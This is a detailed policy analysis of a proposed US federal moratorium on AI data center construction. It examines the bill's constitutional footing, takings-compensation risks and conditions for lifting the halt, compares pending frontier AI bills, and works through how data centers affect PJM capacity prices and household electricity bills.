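The usual basis for Congress's power to regulate data center construction is the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce among the states. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, summarizes a Congressional Research Service report of September 3 on this power. Lower courts have widely held that the internet is both a channel of interstate commerce (a route along which it travels) and an instrumentality of it (a tool for carrying it on). Data centers perform vital functions for the internet, so on this reasoning Congress could directly regulate where and how companies build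 them. The Supreme Court has also allowed Congress to regulate economic activity within one state if such activity, added up across the country, substantially affects interstate commerce.

No court has ruled on whether data centers fall within these categories. In May, *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple* (Davidson, 2026) reported that analysts considered the extent of federal authority over data centers untested. Much of their concern was about bills that would shift control of electricity rates from states to the federal government, which a construction ban would not do. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws on noneconomic conduct, such as carrying a gun near a school, but Congress could much more easily justify regulating the construction of a data center that costs billions of dollars and serves customers in every state.

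A separate rule, the anti-commandeering doctrine, forbids Congress from ordering state officials to act or not to act. A federal law requiring Ohio's officials to refuse permits would violate the doctrine. The Moratorium Act avoids this because it halts construction directly, without giving orders to state permit offices.

A national moratorium would avoid some of the legal objections to state and local ones. In *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, the law firm Vorys lists several grounds for challenging a state or local moratorium, including that a county may lack authority under state law or that its moratorium may place an excessive burden on interstate commerce. Neither objection applies to Congress, which doesn't get its authority from the states and may restrict interstate commerce.

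Vorys also mentions claims that a moratorium is arbitrary or treats similar land uses differently without a reasonable basis. Challengers would have some support for these claims, since the bill would stop a 25 MW weather supercomputer and allow a larger center that stores bank records. But courts generally uphold economic laws if the legislature could have had any rational reason for them, and the belief that liquid-cooled sites are usually AI sites would probably suffice.

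### Whether a halt would take property without payment

Compensation is the more serious legal problem. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land, and developers have already argued that local moratoriums are takings.

Courts decide most regulatory takings claims with a balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York City block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges weigh the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. They consider the whole property, not just the part or use that the government has restricted. If a regulation permanently destroys all economic use of land, the government generally has to pay the owner without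 any balancing.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court did not apply the stricter rule to a 32-month halt on construction. A planning agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a regional plan, and hundreds of owners of vacant lots there sued. The Court held, six to three, that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking, because land recovers its value when the halt ends. It feared that having to pay owners for every pause would push officials to rush their planning. The majority added that any moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism," but declined to make that a rule.

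The decision helps defenders of the Moratorium Act. Their position is stronger than the Tahoe agency's in one respect, because the Tahoe owners could build nothing, while the owner of a proposed data center site could still farm the land, sell it or build a warehouse. A developer who has land and plans but has not started building would have little chance of winning under the stricter rule and probably not much under *Penn Central*.

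A developer with a half-built campus would have a better case. The Tahoe owners lost on the *Penn Central* factors in the trial court and did not appeal that part, so the Supreme Court never weighed them. The trial judge had relied partly on testimony that people in the area held a lot for 25 years on average before building a house. A 32-month delay matters much less to such owners than to a company that has borrowed billions of dollars, ordered chips that will soon be out of date, and put up a building suited to little else. The government could respond that a national halt singles nobody out, and that a developer who broke ground after hundreds of local pauses can't claim to be very surprised.

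The bill's open-ended length also weakens the comparison with Tahoe. The agency there was writing a land use plan and could end the halt by finishing it. Under the Moratorium Act, landowners would have to wait for Congress to pass laws that mostly concern AI products and the economy. In his *Tahoe-Sierra* dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist called the distinction between temporary and permanent bans "tenuous." He noted that the supposedly permanent ban in an earlier case had lasted less than two years, while by his count the Tahoe owners had waited almost six. A court could treat a halt with no end date as effectively permanent. Vorys likewise expects takings claims to be stronger against a moratorium that is a de facto prohibition.

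A developer who won a takings claim would get money, but the moratorium could stay in force. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). After a flood destroyed a church's campground, the county barred rebuilding in the canyon. The Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government owes compensation for the time the taking lasted, even if it later withdraws the regulation. The Court did not decide whether the county had taken the campground, and the California courts later held that it had not.

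Repealing the moratorium therefore would not erase the compensation owed for a taking. Suppose a company had spent $2 billion on an unfinished campus and a court found a taking. If the court set the fair annual value of using the property at 8 percent of that sum, taxpayers would owe the company $160 million for each year of the halt. A few dozen such awards would cost several billion dollars a year. Most claims would probably fail, but Congress could not know in advance how many would succeed.

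The lawsuits over local moratoriums have not yet shown how judges will apply these precedents to data centers. In Hill County, Texas, a developer sued for $100 million. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) explains that the company held rights to buy 800 acres, which it said the county's one-year pause had made worthless. The company argued that this was a taking under both the stricter rule and *Penn Central*. According to WilmerHale, the county repealed the pause two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. The threat of a large claim may have been enough to make a rural county back down, but it would put less pressure on Congress.

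WilmerHale also describes a case in Chatham County, North Carolina, that is closer to what the Moratorium Act would produce. A developer there says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the land use was allowed. The developer claims vested rights, a state-law protection for owners who have relied on an approval. A federal law would override that protection, but the same permit and spending could support a claim for compensation under *Penn Central*.

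Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* advises local governments to lower their legal risk by keeping a moratorium short, applying it only to future projects, exempting applications already filed, and allowing exceptions for hardship. The Moratorium Act does none of these things. Congress could add all four, but exempting projects under way would allow much of the construction that the bill's supporters want to stop. The Congressional Research Service reports that companies have announced funding to build or expand more than 1,000 data centers. The developers that have already spent the most on construction would have the strongest case for both compensation and an exemption.

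## What would have to happen for the moratorium to end

The Moratorium Act has no end date. Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that meet a list of conditions, and only if one of those laws also ended the moratorium in express words. Under section 3(b) of the U.S. Senate text, the laws must "ensure" all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families' well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity."
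- The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers as well as the owners of large technology companies. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and a way to share the companies' wealth with the American people.
- AI data centers built or upgraded after the moratorium do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no government subsidy and create union jobs, and the communities they affect have the power to reject them.

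"Until AI is regulated" therefore covers product safety, labor and tax policy, and local land use. Most of what people in AI policy call regulation falls under product approval alone. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups said they would accept a federal AI law only if it included binding safety standards set by the government, required independent audits, and let states go further. A law that met all these demands would still leave most of the bill's conditions unmet.

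Congress would also have to end the moratorium in express words. If it passed a strict approval law, a tax on AI companies and every one of the data center rules, but left out a sentence ending the moratorium, construction still could not resume. Without this requirement, a developer could break ground and argue in court that Congress had already done enough.

The bill does not assign any agency to decide whether new laws meet the conditions. In practice, Congress would decide by passing a provision that ends the moratorium, and a judge would be unlikely to overrule it. Congress could even end the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, since one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions publicly state the terms for ending the moratorium, but their force is political.

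The bill's export ban could outlast the moratorium, because a law that ended only the construction halt would leave the ban in force. Section 4 would forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. Probably no country has such laws today, so the ban would at first cover allies as well as rivals.

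### How far the frontier AI proposals would go

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

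The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, comes closest to the approval condition because it would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, all members of the House. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties for violations.

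If officials do nothing, a model stays unreleased under the MONITOR Act because it needs their approval, whereas under a power to block, a company that believes it has met the standards can go ahead. The SAFE draft is stricter than the Moratorium Act's list in other ways, though. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, neither of which the Moratorium Act's conditions mention.

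The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, is furthest from the approval condition. Hashim and colleagues say that the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), private verifiers licensed by the government would have assessed developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its "catastrophic risk," which the bill defined as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that put many people out of work or invaded their privacy could pass. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version would also have let the Commerce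 Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company.

Even the MONITOR Act would not fully meet the approval condition, because the Moratorium Act refers to "artificial intelligence products" without defining them. Read literally, that term covers a spam filter, a talking toy and software that helps a hospital schedule its nurses, while the three proposals cover advanced models. If Congress wanted to end the halt, it could treat approval of those models as enough, but that would be less than the bill's wording requires.

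The government already approves some releases informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and received permission for a broad release in July. Such informal approval would not satisfy the Moratorium Act, which requires a law. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration has not published its framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), senators similarly complained that the executive order on pre-release review is voluntary and said that a rigorous process needs a statute.

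The halt could end once Congress enacts the required laws, even if the rules in them have not taken effect. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress accepted that draft as meeting the approval condition and ended the halt in the same law, companies could resume building before most of the safeguards applied. Congress could avoid this by delaying the restart.

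Hashim and colleagues describe no provision on jobs or wealth in any of the three. The closest provision is in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte of California developed the FRONTIER Act. The draft included disclosure requirements for mass layoffs related to AI, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Disclosure would show how many people lost their jobs but would not prevent the losses. And the FRONTIER Act grew only out of the draft's Commerce Department provisions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

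The three proposals would not meet the data center conditions either, because they regulate models, not buildings. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed in September, addresses electricity bills, but states could reject its standard. Sanders's later bill also focuses on the technology. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. That department could run the approval process that the Moratorium Act calls for.

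Counting each requirement separately, the bill sets eight conditions for ending the moratorium, in addition to requiring that it be expressly ended. If Congress passed all three frontier AI proposals, they would cover most of one of those eight conditions.

### Which conditions anyone could verify

Some of the conditions concern what a law says, and anyone can check those by reading it. Others concern what happens afterward.

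| Condition | In the three AI proposals | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of AI products before release | Advanced models only: approval in MONITOR, standards and a power to block in SAFE, a power to block in FRONTIER | Read the law; judging whether a product is safe takes testing |
| Policies to prevent job displacement | None reported | The policies are visible, but their effect is an estimate |
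| Shared wealth | None reported | Tax and payment records; the bill sets no amount |
| No rise in consumers' bills | None reported | Estimate what bills would have been without the site |
| No climate or environmental harm | None reported | Meters and monitors, though few sites could show zero harm |
| Community power to refuse | None reported | Read the law, once it defines the community |
| No subsidy | None reported | Budgets and contracts, once the law defines a subsidy |
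| Union jobs and labor standards | None reported | Payroll records and labor agreements |
| Express end of the moratorium | None reported; no moratorium exists yet | Read the law |

The condition on bills is the hardest to verify, because nobody can observe what a household would have paid without the data center. For example, a utility that spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours has an average price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A typical AI site of about 120 MW, running almost constantly, buys another billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving the site adds $80 million to the utility's annual costs and all customers pay the same price, the average falls to about 9.8 cents. If it adds $150 million, the average rises to about 10.5 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $18 less in the first case and $45 more in the second.

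Whether the site meets the condition therefore depends on an estimate of the cost it added, and the parties will disagree about that estimate. A developer can say that the utility would have replaced an old substation anyway. Consumer advocates can say that the site's demand also raised wholesale electricity prices for customers of other utilities. Fuel prices and storm repairs change bills in the same months. The condition also covers "utility" bills, so a site that generates its own power from gas could arguably violate it by raising the price of heating gas.

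Instead of requiring that no electricity bill rise, a law could set a rule that inspectors can check, such as requiring the developer to pay for every upgrade its site needs. That would be practical, but bills could still rise because the rule wouldn't cover the wholesale price of electricity.

Environmental harm is easier to measure, but almost every data center would fail a test that ruled out any harm, because making cement and steel releases carbon dioxide and backup generators pollute the air when they run. If the law allows small harms or lets developers offset them, somebody will have to set the limits without guidance from the bill.

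The community condition depends on who counts as affected. A town council can vote on the noise from a site within its borders. But if a data center can raise utility bills throughout a service region, the affected community could include a million customers, and the legislation doesn't specify how they would approve or reject a project.

To end the halt, Congress would have to write a law requiring each later project to meet these outcomes, but it wouldn't have to prove any of them first. Some agency would then use forecasts to judge each project's effect on utility bills and pollution before construction began.

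### The halt as a bargaining chip

A supporter of the bill could defend this long list as a bargaining position. Today, if Congress does nothing, companies keep building. Under the moratorium, if Congress does nothing, they can't. Delay would start to cost the industry money, and its lobbyists would have a reason to help pass regulation instead of slowing it down. For this to work, four premises have to hold:

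1. The halt would cost AI companies more than the regulation would.
2. The companies' resistance is a large part of what keeps regulation from passing.
3. The companies would expect Congress to lift the halt if they accepted the regulation.
4. Congress could pass the halt before it could pass the regulation.

The premise about cost is plausible for a developer that is short of compute, at least if restarting requires an approval process, and less plausible if it requires giving up a large share of the company's profits. A firm that already owns many data centers might also be in no hurry to end the halt, because it could charge more for scarce computing capacity while its rivals were unable to build.

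The evidence on industry resistance is mixed. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote on September 13 that "the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a draft from Anthropic, one of those companies, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. These terms are much weaker than requiring approval for every AI product before release, and a halt might push companies to accept more regulation.

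But Congress had not acted even on the kinds of rules that companies said they wanted. Two days after Schiff's post, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three Senate AI proposals had no timetable for a vote. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Quiet lobbying over the details may explain some of the delay. Disagreement among lawmakers probably explains some of it too, and a construction halt gives the companies little power to settle that disagreement.

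The premise about timing looks weakest. A Congress willing to stop construction over the industry's objections could probably pass AI rules that parts of the industry support. Supporters could respond that a halt is simpler, because members who disagree about licensing, liability and taxes can all vote to stop construction and argue about the rules later. That's possible, but they would then have to settle those disagreements to lift the halt.

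One objection is that a divided Congress would turn the pause into a ban, and the record gives this some support. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted AI law as of December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without the subject's consent. In comments that Trahan's office published, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July version of the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, but added that passing such legislation "still seems like a pretty heavy lift." The law that ends the moratorium would have to do much more. Lawmakers who oppose data centers altogether could also keep the halt in place by voting against every bill that would end it.

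A later Congress could repeal the moratorium, as defenders can point out, so "permanent" is the wrong word for it. But repeal would normally require a House majority, 60 senators and a president willing to sign. If 55 senators wanted construction to resume, the other 45 could usually prevent it. The realistic danger is that the halt would last for years after most members had stopped supporting it.

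The reply also weakens the bargaining argument. If companies think they can win a simple repeal, they will lobby for that and have no need to accept regulation. If repeal is out of reach, they will face real pressure to accept regulation, but the moratorium could also become a lasting ban.

### Fixed end dates and Pallone's narrower condition

Most local pauses have a fixed end date, and the AI Now Institute cites a call from Indigenous groups for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands. A fixed date removes most of the worry that the halt would amount to a ban, and would make it easier to defend against takings claims. But a developer could spend a two-year halt buying land, arranging power and ordering equipment, and would have less reason to make concessions as the end approached. Congress could instead end the halt when the laws pass or after three years, whichever comes first.

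Pallone proposed a narrower condition in June. He favored a halt that would last until there is a way to keep data centers from harming the country's air and water or raising its electricity bills, according to his office. This condition covers only harms caused by the data centers themselves and leaves out product approval, jobs and wealth. It fits Pingree's complaints in November better than the bill she was supporting does. Congress could try to meet it with a binding rule on costs and limits on pollution and water use, without first deciding what AI companies may release.

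Pallone's condition would still be hard to verify. In the same remarks he ruled out data centers adding even "a single cent" to what families pay for power, and checking that requires the kind of estimate the parties would fight over. The narrower condition would also give up the bill's leverage over AI itself, because companies could resume building once the air, water and power rules were in place, even if Congress had passed no law on the models they planned to train there.

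## The argument from household electricity bills

Pallone's condition for ending a halt includes power bills, and cost was Pingree's first complaint in November. The argument they share has four premises:

1. Data centers are adding a large load to the grid.
2. That load raises the cost of power and of the grid that delivers it.
3. Households pay part of the increase.
4. A halt on construction would prevent it.

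The best evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for about 67 million people in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Data centers have clearly made electricity more expensive there, and households pay some of the cost. It is much less clear that a moratorium passed in 2027 would lower bills soon, or that it would work better than charging data centers for the costs they cause.

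Of the four lawmakers who spoke on November 17, only Hamawy will represent a district in PJM's territory. Massachusetts and Maine are on New England's grid, and Lansing is on a separate Midwestern grid. Each grid has its own market and balance of supply and demand, so PJM's numbers don't apply to them.

### How much electricity data centers will use

In House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), Pallone warned that data centers "may" use over 15 percent of the nation's electricity by 2030. He was citing the top of the range in a June report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report gives a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent and a central estimate of 11.8 percent. The central estimate amounts to 649 billion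 kilowatt-hours a year, up from 192 billion, or 4.7 percent of national use, in 2024.

The researchers based their estimate on data about the servers and AI chips that companies are buying and plan to buy, rather than on plans for new buildings. They assumed that an AI chip stays in service for five years. They multiplied the number of machines in service by the power each one draws when idle and when working, then added the power used for storage, networking and cooling. They left out cryptocurrency mining.

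Modest changes in these assumptions change the total a lot. If chips last four years, data centers use 590 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030. If companies install 15 percent fewer chips, they use 578 billion. The biggest change comes from how heavily the chips are used. In the central case, servers that answer users' requests run at 20 percent of their capability on average. If that figure is 30 percent, and the servers also draw more power while idle, the total rises to 782 billion. Reaching 15.3 percent requires every uncertain assumption to come out high at once, which Smith and colleagues consider unlikely. Pallone's statement is accurate because he said "may," but 12 percent is a better number for planning.

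The scenario with busier servers adds 133 billion kilowatt-hours a year without any extra chips or buildings, so a moratorium on construction would not prevent that kind of growth.

EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reached a similar range by another method. Using data on operating sites, construction in progress and announced plans, it projects 9 to 17 percent by 2030, about 60 percent higher than its 2024 projection. Estimates based on developers' requests for grid connections run too high, according to Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026). The Berkeley estimate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on those requests.

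Data centers' electricity demand is large and growing fast, but in the Berkeley central case it accounts for a third of the increase in total US demand between 2024 and 2030.

Data centers' share of regional electricity demand matters more for household bills than their share of national demand. PJM's forecast for the year starting in June 2028 includes 21,470 MW of demand from data centers, about 13 percent of expected peak demand. The forecast it used for the year starting in June 2025 included 7,927 MW.

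### How a capacity auction sets prices

PJM runs markets for two different products. One is electricity itself, which generators sell hour by hour. The other is capacity, a promise to be available when the grid needs power. Data centers' effect on prices is easiest to see in the capacity market, which works like this:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a reserve, currently 20 percent. The reserve should keep shortages to about one day in ten years.
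2. Owners of power plants offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM credits each plant only with the output it can count on when supply is tight. Customers can also offer to cut their use.
3. PJM ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive and compares them with a demand curve, under which it pays more per megawatt when capacity is scarce.
4. The point where offers meet the curve sets the price. Every seller whose offer PJM accepts receives that price, including an old plant that would have settled for far less.
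5. The companies that supply customers pay for the capacity, roughly in proportion to their customers' demand at peak times, and pass the cost on.

Because every seller gets the same price, a little extra demand can be very expensive. PJM bought 138,318 MW in its latest auction, so each additional $10 in the daily price per megawatt costs buyers about $500 million a year. A new data center barely moves the price when supply is ample, but when supply is tight it can raise the price of capacity that existing customers were already buying.

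The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The amounts attributed to data centers come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It compares the auction's actual cost with what it would have been if the forecast had included no existing or planned data centers.

| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total charges | Due to data centers | Data centers in the forecast |
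|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 21,470 MW |

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (July 2026) puts the four-auction total at $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent of all capacity charges. Subtracting the other three years from that total leaves $7.3 billion for 2026.

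The amount attributable to data centers fell while their load nearly tripled, in large part because of a price cap that applied to the last three auctions. The cap grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it and instead leaves the region short of capacity. PJM ended the July auction 6,831 MW below its target. The monitor estimated that the previous auction, in December 2025, would have cost another $9.9 billion without the cap, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

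Few new power plants have come so far, even though high prices are supposed to attract them. New plants and upgrades to existing ones added only 525 MW in July. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blames the surge in data centers and friction in global supply chains. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), a report from a New Jersey regulator, adds that investors are wary because nobody knows how much data center load will arrive or which market rules will apply. PJM also acknowledges that a price cap can reduce investment.

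Pallone also said ratepayers "paid over $9 billion last year" for the electricity that data centers need, and credited the estimate to the grid operator. The figure probably comes from these auctions. RTO Insider, another trade publication, reports that the market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one year's capacity charges to data centers. If Pallone meant that figure, he was citing the rise in capacity charges for all customers, including the data centers themselves, in the year that ended in May 2026.

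Some analysts blame the design of the capacity market more than data centers' demand. In *Full of Cold Air*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis has commercial ties to the industry because it sells forecasts of the grid and of data centers' power orders, but it and the monitor can both be right. The monitor estimates what the auctions would have cost under the same rules without data centers, while SemiAnalysis estimates what they would have cost with the same data centers and a better model. The extra costs they find overlap and should not be added together, because a badly designed auction makes each new data center more expensive for everyone else.

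In the first half of 2026, the total wholesale price of power in PJM was $114.50 per megawatt-hour. The monitor calculates that it would have been $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity charges. For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the difference is about $111 a year, or $9 a month, if suppliers pass it on in full.

That estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on the price of electricity itself or on transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). Both effects should raise the total, since serving more demand means running costlier plants and building more lines, but the monitor gives no amount for either.

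### How regulators divide the cost

A higher wholesale cost doesn't automatically raise household bills. State regulators first decide how much money each utility may collect in a year. The total covers fuel, wages, upkeep, depreciation of equipment, and a return on what the utility has invested. Regulators then divide that total among classes of customers, usually households, smaller businesses and large industrial users.

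The division depends on what causes each cost. Regulators typically assign fuel costs by the kilowatt-hours each class uses, meter and billing costs by the number of customers, and the costs of plants and major lines by each class's share of peak demand. Reasonable people can disagree about how to divide the costs of plants and lines. Suppose households use 40 percent of a utility's electricity over the year but make up half of the demand on the hottest evening. They would pay $40 million toward a $100 million project if its cost were divided by annual use, and $50 million if it were divided by peak demand. A data center uses electricity at a fairly constant rate day and night, so rules based on the peak tend to favor it.

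If a utility builds for a data center that opens two years late, its other customers may cover the cost during the delay. Some of the decisions that affect bills are federal. In *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, Howland (2026) reported that consumer advocates from five states faulted a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) order for not settling who pays for upgrades to PJM's network.

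Capacity charges from PJM's latest auction total $16.4 billion. If data centers pay in proportion to their 13 percent of peak demand, they will owe about $2.1 billion and other customers will owe $14.3 billion. Without data centers, those other customers would have owed $10.1 billion. By this rough estimate, they pay an extra $4.2 billion, two-thirds of the increase that the monitor attributes to data centers. Households share that extra cost with shops, offices and factories.

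Actual payments will be somewhat lower because, as PJM notes, some utilities own their plants or have long-term contracts and so avoid the auction price. But if the data centers arrive late, other customers will also pay part of the $2.1 billion. Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), offices that represent ratepayers in PJM, make the same complaint more strongly, describing their clients as the people "paying for this extraordinary data center load."

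### Studies that point in opposite directions

Not all studies of retail prices find that large new customers raise bills. In 2025 Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states and found that those where demand grew more between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. This is probably because much of a utility's cost is fixed, so the same plants and wires cost less per kilowatt-hour when sales grow.

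In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the state legislature's audit commission concluded in December 2024 that data centers were paying their share of costs under the rates then in force. But it expected their continued growth to raise costs for everyone, because utilities would have to build so much new infrastructure. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month, not counting inflation.

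An example with round numbers shows that these findings are compatible. Suppose a utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a total cost of $2.4 billion, an average of 12 cents each. A new 500 MW data center then runs for the equivalent of 8,000 hours a year at full power, and so buys 4 billion kilowatt-hours. Like many large customers, it pays a lower rate than households, here 8 cents, so the utility collects $320 million from it.

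If the utility has spare capacity, serving the data center costs little. Fuel at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to $120 million, and the local connection adds $40 million a year. The utility collects $160 million more than it spends and can use that to lower other customers' rates.

Suppose the utility has no spare capacity. It has to build new transmission lines and a 600 MW plant, enough for the data center plus a 20 percent reserve. These cost $2.5 billion, and the utility recovers 12 percent of that, or $300 million, each year. Serving the data center then costs $460 million a year, and other customers pay the $140 million that the data center's bill doesn't cover.

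| | Before the data center | With spare capacity | With a new plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center pays | – | $320 million | $320 million |
| Extra cost of serving it | – | $160 million | $460 million |
| Other customers pay | $2.40 billion | $2.24 billion | $2.54 billion |
| Their average price | 12.0 cents | 11.2 cents | 12.7 cents |
| Household using 10,000 kWh | $1,200 a year | $1,120 a year | $1,270 a year |

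The same data center lowers a household's bills by $80 a year in one case and raises them by $70 in the other. The effect depends as much on the rate the data center pays as on the spare capacity. If regulators set that rate at 11.5 cents, the data center would cover the whole cost of the new plant and other customers' bills would stay the same.

In the same example, if the data center closes after the utility has built everything, fuel costs disappear, but the plant, lines and connection still cost $340 million a year. Unless the utility finds another buyer, the average price for everyone else rises to 13.7 cents, and the household pays $170 a year more than it did before the data center came.

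Wiser and colleagues studied years when many utilities had spare capacity. PJM has now fallen short of its target in two auctions in a row, so it is closer to the case where a new plant is needed. Other regions may still be closer to the case with spare capacity, and a halt there would give up a saving.

### Whether a halt would lower bills

Bills have also risen for reasons that have little to do with data centers. Pallone said electricity prices nationwide were 18 percent higher than when Trump took office, but that increase includes the costs of fuel, storm damage and replacing old poles and wires. Wiser and colleagues found that spending on local distribution networks was a major reason rates rose in many states, and that wildfires and storms contributed heavily in some.

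Even in PJM, most of the recent increase in wholesale power costs did not come from data centers. Wholesale power cost $38.34 more per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Electricity itself accounted for $23.47, capacity for $13.22 and transmission for $1.06. PJM's market monitor traces $11.11 to data centers, which is at most 29 percent of the increase.

Weather explains some of the rest. Electricity alone cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January, compared with $44 in April, and January accounted for a third of the half-year's wholesale costs. The August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows that the monitor asked gas plants for records of what they paid for fuel between January 24 and 31, after Winter Storm Fern. But average electricity prices had already risen 50 percent in 2025, when total demand grew by 3.4 percent, according to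 Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Data centers probably contributed to that rise, since they were part of the demand, but a halt on new ones would not lower gas prices or repair storm-damaged lines.

#### Costs of data centers that don't exist yet

A halt would be well aimed in one respect, because unbuilt data centers accounted for most of the cost. Utility Dive reported that they made up about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction. Customers will pay more from June 2027 because PJM expects these centers to be built. If Congress had stopped them before the auction and PJM had removed them from its forecast, customers would have avoided nearly all of that cost.

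Even without data centers, bills would not have returned to their old level. The July 2026 auction would still have cost about $10.1 billion, more than four times the total for the year that started in June 2024. One reason is that the agreement on the price cap also set a floor of $175 per megawatt per day. At that price, the quantity PJM bought in July would have cost $8.8 billion.

A halt could also raise some bills. The Moratorium Act would also stop work on data centers already under construction, and utilities have started building plants and lines to serve them. The utilities' other customers could end up like the household in the example that pays $170 more after the data center leaves. Contracts that require developers to make a minimum payment would protect these customers, unless the developers could persuade a court that a federal ban excuses them from paying.

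PJM could get much of the benefit without a halt by using a more cautious forecast, and it has already started to do so. Power Magazine reported in January that PJM had cut its forecast of peak demand in summer 2028 by 4,414 MW, partly because it was vetting requests from data centers more strictly. In the fall, utilities lowered their own forecasts of large new customers. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that this might shrink an emergency purchase of power supplies from 6,800 MW to 630 MW.

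Local opposition may reduce the forecast further. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter from the state's advocate for ratepayers, cites the "worsening climate for local approvals of data centers" as a reason to expect a different forecast next year. If so, the pauses that towns and counties have passed could already be helping ratepayers across the region.

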